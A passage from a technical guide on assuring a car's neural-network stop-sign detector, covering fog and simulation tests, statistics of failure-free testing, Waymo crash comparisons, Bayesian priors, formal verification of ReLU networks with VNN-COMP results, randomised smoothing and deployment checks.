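| Visibility | Sign 80 m away | Sign 20 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 0.70 |

A setting of 0.5 corresponds to visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly thin fog, when the sign is 80 metres away, the distance in the safety requirement. If visibility is 100 metres, the equivalent setting falls to 0.5 only when the sign is 23 metres away. The car could stop comfortably within 23 metres only if it were travelling at less than about 12 metres a second, so the haze result could justify driving in such fog only at a reduced speed.

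The formula also leaves out the glare of headlights reflected by fog at night and the droplets that collect on a lens. The result does not show whether the detector matches a competent driver in fog, which Hawkins requires. As with the synthetic rain, the carmaker could check the result against real images by filming signs in fog and measuring the visibility each time.

### Testing the whole car

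Tests on images can't show whether the car stops. In a simulator, engineers can repeat one approach to a junction thousands of times, varying the speed, the fog and how much of the sign is hidden, and count how often the car fails to stop. Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended such simulated system tests in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), after reviewing research and holding workshops with Swedish carmakers and suppliers.

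Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that it represents the real operating environment, and warn that simulators often reproduce sensor noise badly, including the effect of reflections on laser sensors. Hardware-in-the-loop testing reduces the gap between simulation and reality by connecting real equipment, such as the car's computer, to the simulated world. The team can also test the complete car on a track with an experienced driver, using real signs and brakes.

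In a shadow deployment, the new detector runs in cars on ordinary roads while an established system drives. The carmaker can compare the detector's output with its stored map and review every mapped stop sign that the detector did not report, though signs missing from the map need another check. A shadow deployment provides realistic evidence without letting the detector's mistakes affect the car, but it can't show how the car would behave if they did, for instance whether a false alarm would make it brake sharply in front of a lorry. To find that out, the carmaker has to let the detector influence the brakes, first on a track and then on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over.

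## Calculating what test results prove about failure rates

A detector that finds all 100 stop signs in a test may still miss one sign in 50 on the road. A detector with that miss rate has about a 13% chance of finding 100 signs in a row. The carmaker can't learn the true miss rate from a test, but can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose the detector misses each sign with probability *p*, and one miss makes another no more likely. Its chance of getting through *n* signs without a miss is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of signs the team needs to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence:

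```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
  ≈ 3 / p   when p is small

p = 1 in 1,000:  n = 2,995
p = 1 in 5,000:  n = 14,978
```

If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would finish without a miss. The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that this detector meets the limit, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

A good detector can fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995 signs. The team can allow one miss if it tests more signs, about 4,740, which cuts the good detector's risk of failing to 8%. The team has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 signs and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing a miss, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

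It would take about 5.2 million tests to show that the detector's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of its 1,728 combinations of conditions. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 in every combination would still pass in about 86 of them by luck.

All these figures rest on four assumptions:

- The tests are independent.
- The labels are correct, since a miss goes uncounted if labellers overlooked the sign too.
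- The model stays the same. If the team retrains the detector after a miss, it has a new model and has to start counting again.
- The samples occur in the test as often as they do in use. The verification data contains extra images of difficult conditions, so the team has to weight each condition's result by how common that condition is on the road.

### How many tests a video contains

Video frames break the first assumption, because misses tend to cluster on the same signs. A standard formula converts a number of related frames into an equivalent number of independent ones. In it, a correlation of 0 means that frames of the same sign are independent, and 1 means that the detector finds a sign in all its frames or in none. With 40 frames of each sign and a correlation of 0.5:

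```
equivalent frames = frames / (1 + (frames per sign − 1) × correlation)
                  = 10,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.5)
                  = about 490
```

If the detector misses none of 10,000 independent frames, the team can claim a miss rate below about 1 in 3,300. With 490 independent frames, it can claim only a rate below about 1 in 160. The conversion from 10,000 frames to 490 is approximate, because the formula describes how precisely the team can estimate an average, but the test still supports a weaker claim than 10,000 independent frames would.

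Filming the same signs for longer would add little evidence. The 10,000 frames show 250 signs, and at this correlation no number of frames of those signs can provide more evidence than 500 independent frames. To match 2,995 independent frames, the team would have to film about 1,535 different signs at 40 frames each.

The team also has to get the correlation between frames from another source, because a test without misses gives the same result in every frame and can't be used to estimate it. Counting each sign once, as in the per-sign requirement, avoids this problem if the team spreads its tests over many days and routes.

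Another approach is to model the dependence directly. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, do this for an unmanned aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. In their model, the aircraft's position at each moment depends on its previous position and on the network's previous estimates. They use the model to calculate the probability that the aircraft stays within two metres of the runway's centre line. They fitted the model to data from a flight simulator, so the probability is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

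### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, one computer would need 342,000 years, and 10,000 computers would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that requirement would run for an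 average of 1.14 million years before failing.

They also examined ways around the problem, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment they cite, removing bugs from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one, and only another long period without failures can rule that out.

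Another idea is to combine several systems that fail independently. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate of joint failures were one in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show none, and engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for every version. The same objection applies to running several neural networks side by side.

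Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely receive an input. By Butler and Finelli's formula, about 16 months of testing could show that a system meets the aviation target if it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A camera detector handles ten frames a second, so testing it at that speed takes as long as real use.

Littlewood and Strigini show that, after any period without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give a system even odds of running as long again without failing. A billion failure-free hours therefore justify only a 50% chance of another billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

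The stop-sign detector has a much easier target. A car that meets a new stop sign every two miles must drive about 30,000 miles to meet 14,978 of them. Showing that the whole car drives through at most one stop sign per 100,000 miles takes about 300,000 miles of driving. Testing becomes impractical for claims about deaths.

### Counting miles

US traffic causes roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need about 5.4 billion miles to rule out chance. Over that distance it would have about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers.

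Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars could require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of test driving. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

Ten years later, a driverless taxi fleet has reached the lower end of that range. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company's detailed tables run to March 2026 and 220.6 million miles:

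| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The bottom row amounts to about three crashes, compared with the 50 the benchmark predicts. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the gap. The evidence is strong because the difference is large and the events are fairly common.

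The evidence is much weaker for deaths, which Waymo combines with serious injuries. At the rough national rate, 2.7 deaths would be expected over 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate is below the national rate.

The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo built it from police crash reports and mileage records for the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies greatly by location, with 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

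The company raised the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the US road safety regulator estimates are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.66 and the reduction to about 73%. The company did not adjust the benchmarks for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The mileage records are yearly averages, so the benchmark can't account for higher crash rates late at night. The comparison leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have contributed to without touching anyone, because police data would not list such a car either. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, which is reasonable for judging whether the taxis improve on today's traffic but doesn't show how they compare with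 a sober, attentive driver. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) objected that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

Waymo's crash data don't contradict Kalra and Paddock, because the cars drove those miles after release. The system also kept changing during those miles, while the zero-failure rule applies only to a fixed system. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its cars are ready.

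### Adding what the team already knew

The zero-failure rule ignores all evidence from before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach. Its author, who helped rework their problem, argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how far test driving raises the confidence those precautions already justify.

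Assessors can use Bayesian inference to calculate how probable each possible miss rate is, given a detector's test result. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate before the test. After the test, they multiply each probability by the chance that a detector with that miss rate would produce the observed result, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. The prior is the weak point, because few people could justify a probability for every possible rate.

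*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior. An assessor might be 80% confident that the detector misses at most 1 sign in 10,000 and have no view beyond that. The method uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this statement.

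Suppose the required limit is 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where a detector breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After 1,731 signs without a miss:

```
meets the limit:   0.8 × 0.9999^1,731 = 0.673
breaks the limit:  0.2 × 0.999^1,731  = 0.035
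confidence         = 0.673 / (0.673 + 0.035) = 95%
```

The number of tests depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Signs without a miss for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs more tests than the 2,995 of the zero-failure rule, because the 95% here is the probability that this detector meets the limit, which is a stronger claim than the rule makes. If an assessor starts at 80% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the 1,731 tests support 83% confidence instead of 95%.

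So the prior needs evidence of its own, which could come from the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion of a development method. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the chance that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successful detectors would give a prior of 80%. But success here means a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and showing that with 95% confidence requires testing each of the three on about 30,000 signs. The new detector must also resemble the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

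Zhao and colleagues suggest mathematical proof as another source for the prior. A verification tool can sometimes prove that a network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a known example. If such regions covered 99.99% of the inputs that occur in use, and each example's label held throughout its region, the error rate could be at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor's confidence in that bound would then depend on how likely it is that the tool has a bug or that a label changes within a region. Their example uses one-dimensional inputs, but regions around known photographs cover almost none of the possible images, so this argument can't yet supply a prior for the stop-sign detector.

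In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to make the idea practical. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, and measure how often the network errs there. On a simple problem with 62,500 cells, their upper limit on the error rate was 0.49%, well below the network's 1.8% error rate on ordinary test data.

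Part of the gap may come from how Dong and colleagues mark the answers. Where a cell contains no labelled data, they take the network's majority answer as correct. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there. The method rests on seven assumptions, which they state openly, but its narrow limit doesn't account for the chance that one of them is false, so a prior built this way would be too optimistic.

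For conventional software, an assessor may also have some confidence that the program contains no faults, which is a powerful prior. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider such confidence unrealistic for machine learning because failures are too easy to find.

Conservative Bayesian inference also assumes that tests are independent and that the system's use does not change. Zhao and colleagues report a belief that correlation between tests hardly matters when failures are rare, but say that this needs more study. Correlation plainly matters among 40 frames of the same sign, so the numbers in the table have to be numbers of signs, not frames.

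### Estimates for each situation

A single failure rate can also hide where the failures occur. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each situation, such as fog at dusk. Each success or failure updates only the estimate for the situation in which it happened. If the situation is uncertain, the method splits the result between the possible situations. It then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

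Every estimate comes with an uncertainty between 0 and 1 that shrinks as data arrives. The method in effect adds two imaginary results to the real ones, by default one success and one failure:

```
estimate    = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)
```

Herd and colleagues tested a modern object detector on a public set of driving images and counted how many of the labelled people it found:

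| Situation | People found | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Despite its apparent precision, the pooled figure describes performance on clear days and hides a sharp drop in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, they got the same average of 0.653 but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined figure accounts for how little data some situations have.

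They treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a condition that needs more data, but the results already suggest a weakness there. If the 22 results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people found is about 8% to 45%, well below the result for clear days. But several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, and the method counts each person as a separate trial. It would then understate the uncertainty, just as it would if it counted 10,000 frames of 250 signs as 10,000 independent trials.

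With so few trials, the imaginary results also affect the estimates. The estimate for fog varies between 0.22 and 0.28 depending on whether they are assumed to be mostly failures or mostly successes, while the estimate for clear days barely changes. Wrong weather labels distort the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues moved results from clear days into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose visibly even when only a small share of the data was mislabelled.

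The method also counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car. It gives old results as much weight as new ones, so it would be slow to reflect a decline after release. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. With 1,728 combinations, most of the stop-sign detector's estimates would rest on little more than the two imaginary results. The carmaker could merge combinations that affect the camera in similar ways, but it would have to justify each merger, because pooling fog with clear weather hid the failures.

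## Proving properties of the network mathematically

However many distances testers try, the eight-neuron braking network could still fail at a distance between two of them. Formal verification addresses this by calculating with the network's weights, so that one result covers every input in a chosen set.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that must hold for all of them. For the braking network, the set could be every distance up to 59 metres with a sign ahead, and the property could be that the network outputs "brake". For an image classifier, engineers usually start from one photograph of a stop sign and let every pixel change by up to a small limit. The property, called local robustness, is that the label stays the same.

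A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also return "unknown", often because it ran out of time.

A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. A program that tries a million random inputs and then reports a proof is unsound, because an input it didn't try might violate the property. Soundness matters more for assurance, since an "unknown" result only causes delay, but a false proof could lead someone to deploy a defective network.

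### One property, three methods

The function that replaces negative sums with zero is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Two of them make a network small enough to verify by hand:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)     for x between −1 and 1
property: y is at most 1.5
```

With interval bounds, the tool works out the range of each neuron separately. Both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. The method is sound, but it can't prove the property because it doesn't account for the two ReLUs never being large at the same time.

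The tool splits the inputs at x = 0. Below zero, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Above zero, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. The sum is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property.

**Linear bounds.** The tool replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. If the input *s* of a ReLU ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the line is:

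```
ReLU(s) ≤ u × (s − l) / (u − l)

ReLU(x)  ≤ ( x + 1) / 2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1) / 2
y        ≤ 1
```

The *x* terms cancel, so this method also gives 1, without splitting. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that no straight line gives a tighter upper bound if the tool has only *l* and *u*.

### Combining linear bounds with splitting

Linear bounds can fail too. Suppose the tool has to prove that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is at most 0.6 over the same range. The true maximum is 0.5. To bound y from above, the tool needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. Any line *a* × (2x − 1) with *a* between 0 and 1 lies below the second ReLU, but even the best choice, *a* = 0.25, gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is too high. The tool therefore splits the range at x = 0. In the lower half, both ReLUs are 0, so y is 0. In the upper half,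 the first ReLU is exactly x, and setting *a* = 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.5, which proves the property.

The leading tools are built on this combination, which is called branch and bound. They adjust the slopes automatically, split only the cases that the bounds leave unresolved, and run many cases at once on graphics processors.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with *N* of them has 2^*N* possible patterns. The query is easy within one pattern, because the network is then a linear function, but 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Many of these never occur, and a neuron that stays on or off throughout the input set needs no split. In the braking network, with a sign ahead and only the distance varying, each of the eight neurons can switch at most once, which divides the road into at most nine stretches. The output is linear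 on each stretch, so checking it at the ten end points covers every distance.

Some tools instead describe each neuron's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1, and pass the problem to a general-purpose solver. Gokavarapu proves that this description is exact if the bounds *l* and *u* are correct for every neuron. A mistake in one early bound can therefore invalidate the tool's whole proof.

### From ACAS Xu to a yearly competition

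The field grew out of work on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Each network outputs scores for five turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

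In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, which adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. It delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu queries took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In that competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. ACAS Xu suits formal verification unusually well because it has few inputs and they have a physical meaning. One query can cover a whole class of encounters, whereas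 a query about an image usually covers only small changes to one photograph.

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, settling 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. That figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the queries concern two tiny sentence classifiers. Its results vary widely between groups of networks:

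| Networks (2026) | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
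| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some queries on VGG-16, the largest network here, let only a single pixel change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but use more complicated operations, and the people who proposed them had removed the easy queries.

The traffic-sign classifiers were trained on the German benchmark of cropped signs, and most of their weights can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 queries about them in either year, though in 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43.

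A cut-down version of the object detector YOLO gave better results, with 66 of 72 queries proved in 2026. The property was that at least one box still reports the same object when the pixels change slightly. A carmaker could check the same property for a stop sign, but the images here were only 52 pixels square, and a million-pixel frame has about 370 times as many input values. The property also doesn't cover false alarms or errors in the sign's position.

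### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The competition's judges accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

SoundnessBench tests whether verification tools report false proofs, using queries with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 queries, though its developers had also designed the benchmark, which may have helped. The tools CORA and NeuralSAT reported false proofs for 18 and 12 of the same queries, respectively.

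These claims counted as wrong under only one of two scoring rules. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another, because the machines round numbers differently. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerant score is more useful here because an engineer should not rely on a property whose truth depends on the computer.

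The choice of rule changed some results greatly. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV claimed 190 proofs out of 200 and came first under the strict rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those proofs turned out to be false and NNV came last. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. SobolBox samples inputs, and its proofs are openly described as unsound. It got credit for 795 proofs about the sentence classifiers under the strict rule, but only 413 under the tolerant rule.

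In 2026 the judges raised the tolerance to one ten-thousandth but stopped letting counterexamples that depend on this tolerance refute another tool's proof. This avoids penalizing tools for rounding errors, but it leaves contradictory results unresolved. On 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one query therefore has both a reported proof and a reported counterexample, but no tool lost points.

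A false proof can also go undetected because no one finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about the vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most queries with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other networks, so its perfect score on the vision transformers needs confirmation.

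The published error counts should also be read with care. Agate had 955 incorrect results in 2026, but its developer blames a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result. Vibecheck, which two researchers built mostly by directing the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months, had none and came second. But a tool with no incorrect results in a competition may still have a bug that no query triggered. A carmaker that relies on a proof should at least repeat it with a second tool that shares no code with the first.

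### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it never examines the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that its label can't change as long as the change to the image is smaller than a certified radius:

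```
radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))
       = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)      when pB = 1 − pA
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and *pB* is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The radius measures the total change, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

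Nobody knows *pA* exactly, so the team estimates it by sampling. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "stop sign". The zero-failure rule then gives a lower limit on *pA* with 99.9% confidence:

```
pA     = 0.001^(1/1,000)    = 0.9931
radius = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9931) = 0.62
```

The 99.9% refers to the sampling of noisy copies, which has at most a 0.1% chance of producing too large a radius. A team that certifies 1,000 images should therefore expect at most about one bad certificate. If the estimate of *pA* is sound, no attack within the radius can succeed.

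In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a radius of 0.62 allows every value to change by only about 0.0056, or 1.4 of the usual 255 brightness levels. If pixels differ from the haze colour by 0.4 on average, the haze formula used to test the stop-sign detector would exceed this radius at a setting of about 0.014. The detector was supposed to withstand a setting of 0.5. Sampling 100,000 copies would extend the radius only to 0.95, even if they all agreed.

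The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to use that classifier. At ten frames a second and 1,000 copies of each frame, the car's computer would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. With fewer copies, the classifier might sometimes return a different label from the one the team certified.

### What a proof about images is worth

Suppose the carmaker proves local robustness around 10,000 photographs of stop signs. The proof doesn't cover a sign that looks different from all of them, such as one behind a new kind of fence. If a labeller marked a no-entry sign as a stop sign, the proof shows only that the network gives the same wrong label to slightly altered versions of that photograph. Proofs of this kind therefore can't replace estimating the miss rate by testing the network on new signs.

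Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best such networks. One classified 57% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the tool α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both right and robust to pixel changes of up to 3% of the range on 35%. The record holder in adversarial tests classified 94% correctly and withstood attacks on 74%, though the second figure is not proven. The first network's lower scores came mainly from training for provability, since the verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images. A carmaker that worries more about signs hidden behind branches than about hostile changes to pixels should prefer the more accurate network.

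Weather is even harder to handle because a query needs a mathematically defined set of inputs. Letting each pixel take any value between its clear and foggy appearance would define such a set, but the set would also include images in which only the letters of the sign fade into the background. A tool would report these as counterexamples even though no fog produces them.

### Disturbances with a physical meaning

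Researchers have responded by describing the disturbance with a few meaningful quantities. Haze is the easiest case because each pixel in the haze formula changes linearly with the setting *h*, so engineers can add the formula to the front of the network as a layer whose only input is *h*. They can then try to prove that the network finds the sign for every *h* from 0 to 0.5. A proof would rule out the possibility, raised by Paterson and colleagues, that the network might pass at one setting and fail at a lower one, but it would apply only to evenly spread haze, not to real fog.

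When a disturbance has no formula, a second network can generate the images. One VNN-COMP benchmark attaches such a generator to a handwritten-digit classifier and tests whether the classifier recognises every slanted version of a digit that the generator can produce. Several tools settled all 72 queries. Another benchmark uses generated camera images of a vehicle at a stated distance and tests whether a network estimates that distance correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of its 21 queries and found counterexamples to 12. These results hold only for the generator's images, so a carmaker would still need evidence that real fog looks like generated fog.

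The proven range of camera movement can be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, tools settled 99 of 100 queries about objects in a room, but the queries covered camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A car at 20 metres a second moves two metres between frames, about 200,000 times the distance covered in those queries.

Proofs are more useful for control, where a network repeatedly reads a few measurements and acts on them. Engineers can combine the controller with a model of how the vehicle moves and verify the whole loop. For a car approaching a stop line, they might define a set of safe combinations of speed and distance, then prove two properties:

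- Every combination in the set has the car short of the line.
- From any combination in the set, the next step leads to another one in the set.

Together these guarantee that a car that starts in the set never crosses the line, however long it drives. The proof covers every state in the set, not just those near chosen examples. The cersyve benchmark contains 12 such queries about systems described by two to six quantities. In 2026, three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

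This kind of proof answers the objection about chosen examples, but only for systems with few inputs. It also relies on the model of the vehicle. In a similar benchmark for a small drone, another neural network approximates the drone's motion, so a proof applies to the approximation. For the stop-sign car, the proof would assume that the controller knows the distance to the line, but the controller doesn't have that information if the sign is missed.

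### Certificates that a separate program can check

Users need not trust a verifier if it supplies evidence that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, the evidence can be a list of multipliers. To prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5, the tool assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. With *z1* and *z2* for the two ReLUs:

```
constraint            meaning                     multiplier
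z1 − x/2 ≤  0.5       line above ReLU(x)          1
z2 + x/2 ≤  0.5       line above ReLU(−x)         1
−z1 − z2 ≤ −1.5       y is at least 1.5           1

sum:   0 ≤ −0.5       impossible
```

The certificate is a list of multipliers, 1, 1, 1, with one for each constraint. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. If every variable cancels and the resulting statement is impossible, the constraints can't all hold. Checking the multipliers takes only simple arithmetic, though finding them may take a long search. Gokavarapu's checker uses exact fractions, so it can't accept a certificate that is wrong because of rounding errors in the verifier.

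A full proof needs more than one such list. The checker must also confirm the lines above the ReLUs, which depend on the bounds for each neuron. If the tool split the inputs, every case needs its own certificate, and the cases together must cover the whole input set. Gokavarapu proves that an impossible case needs at most one more non-zero multiplier than it has variables. For an ACAS Xu network with about 610 variables, the limit is about 611 multipliers per case. A proof with a million cases could still need hundreds of millions of multipliers.

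The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool. This requirement would have exposed the false claims about SoundnessBench even if nobody had found the hidden counterexamples. A certificate can't show that the property was the right one to prove. It also applies to the network as written in exact arithmetic, while the car's computer rounds its results and may run a compressed version.

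## Checking speed and correctness on the deployed system

A car runs a deployed implementation of the network, which engineers usually produce from the trained network in four steps. Each step can change the detector's outputs or its speed.

| Step | What engineers do | What can change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Save the network in a format that other software can read | Operations without an exact equivalent, image resizing, colour order | Outputs on the same raw camera frames |
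| Compression | Shrink the network or store its numbers more coarsely | Accuracy and robustness | All verification and stress tests |
| Compilation | Translate the network into fast code for a particular chip | Rounding, order of calculations, compiler bugs | Compiled outputs against uncompiled ones |
| Execution | Run the code in the car beside other programs | Speed, memory, energy and sometimes outputs | Timing under full load, whole-car tests |

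In aviation, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls for checks of execution time, memory use and accuracy after these conversions. It describes as fundamental that performance guarantees still hold on the operational platform. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to evaluate differences between the development and target environments. Hawkins follows that specification for the stop-sign detector but assumes that someone else deals with faults in the execution platform.

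### Speed, memory, energy and cost

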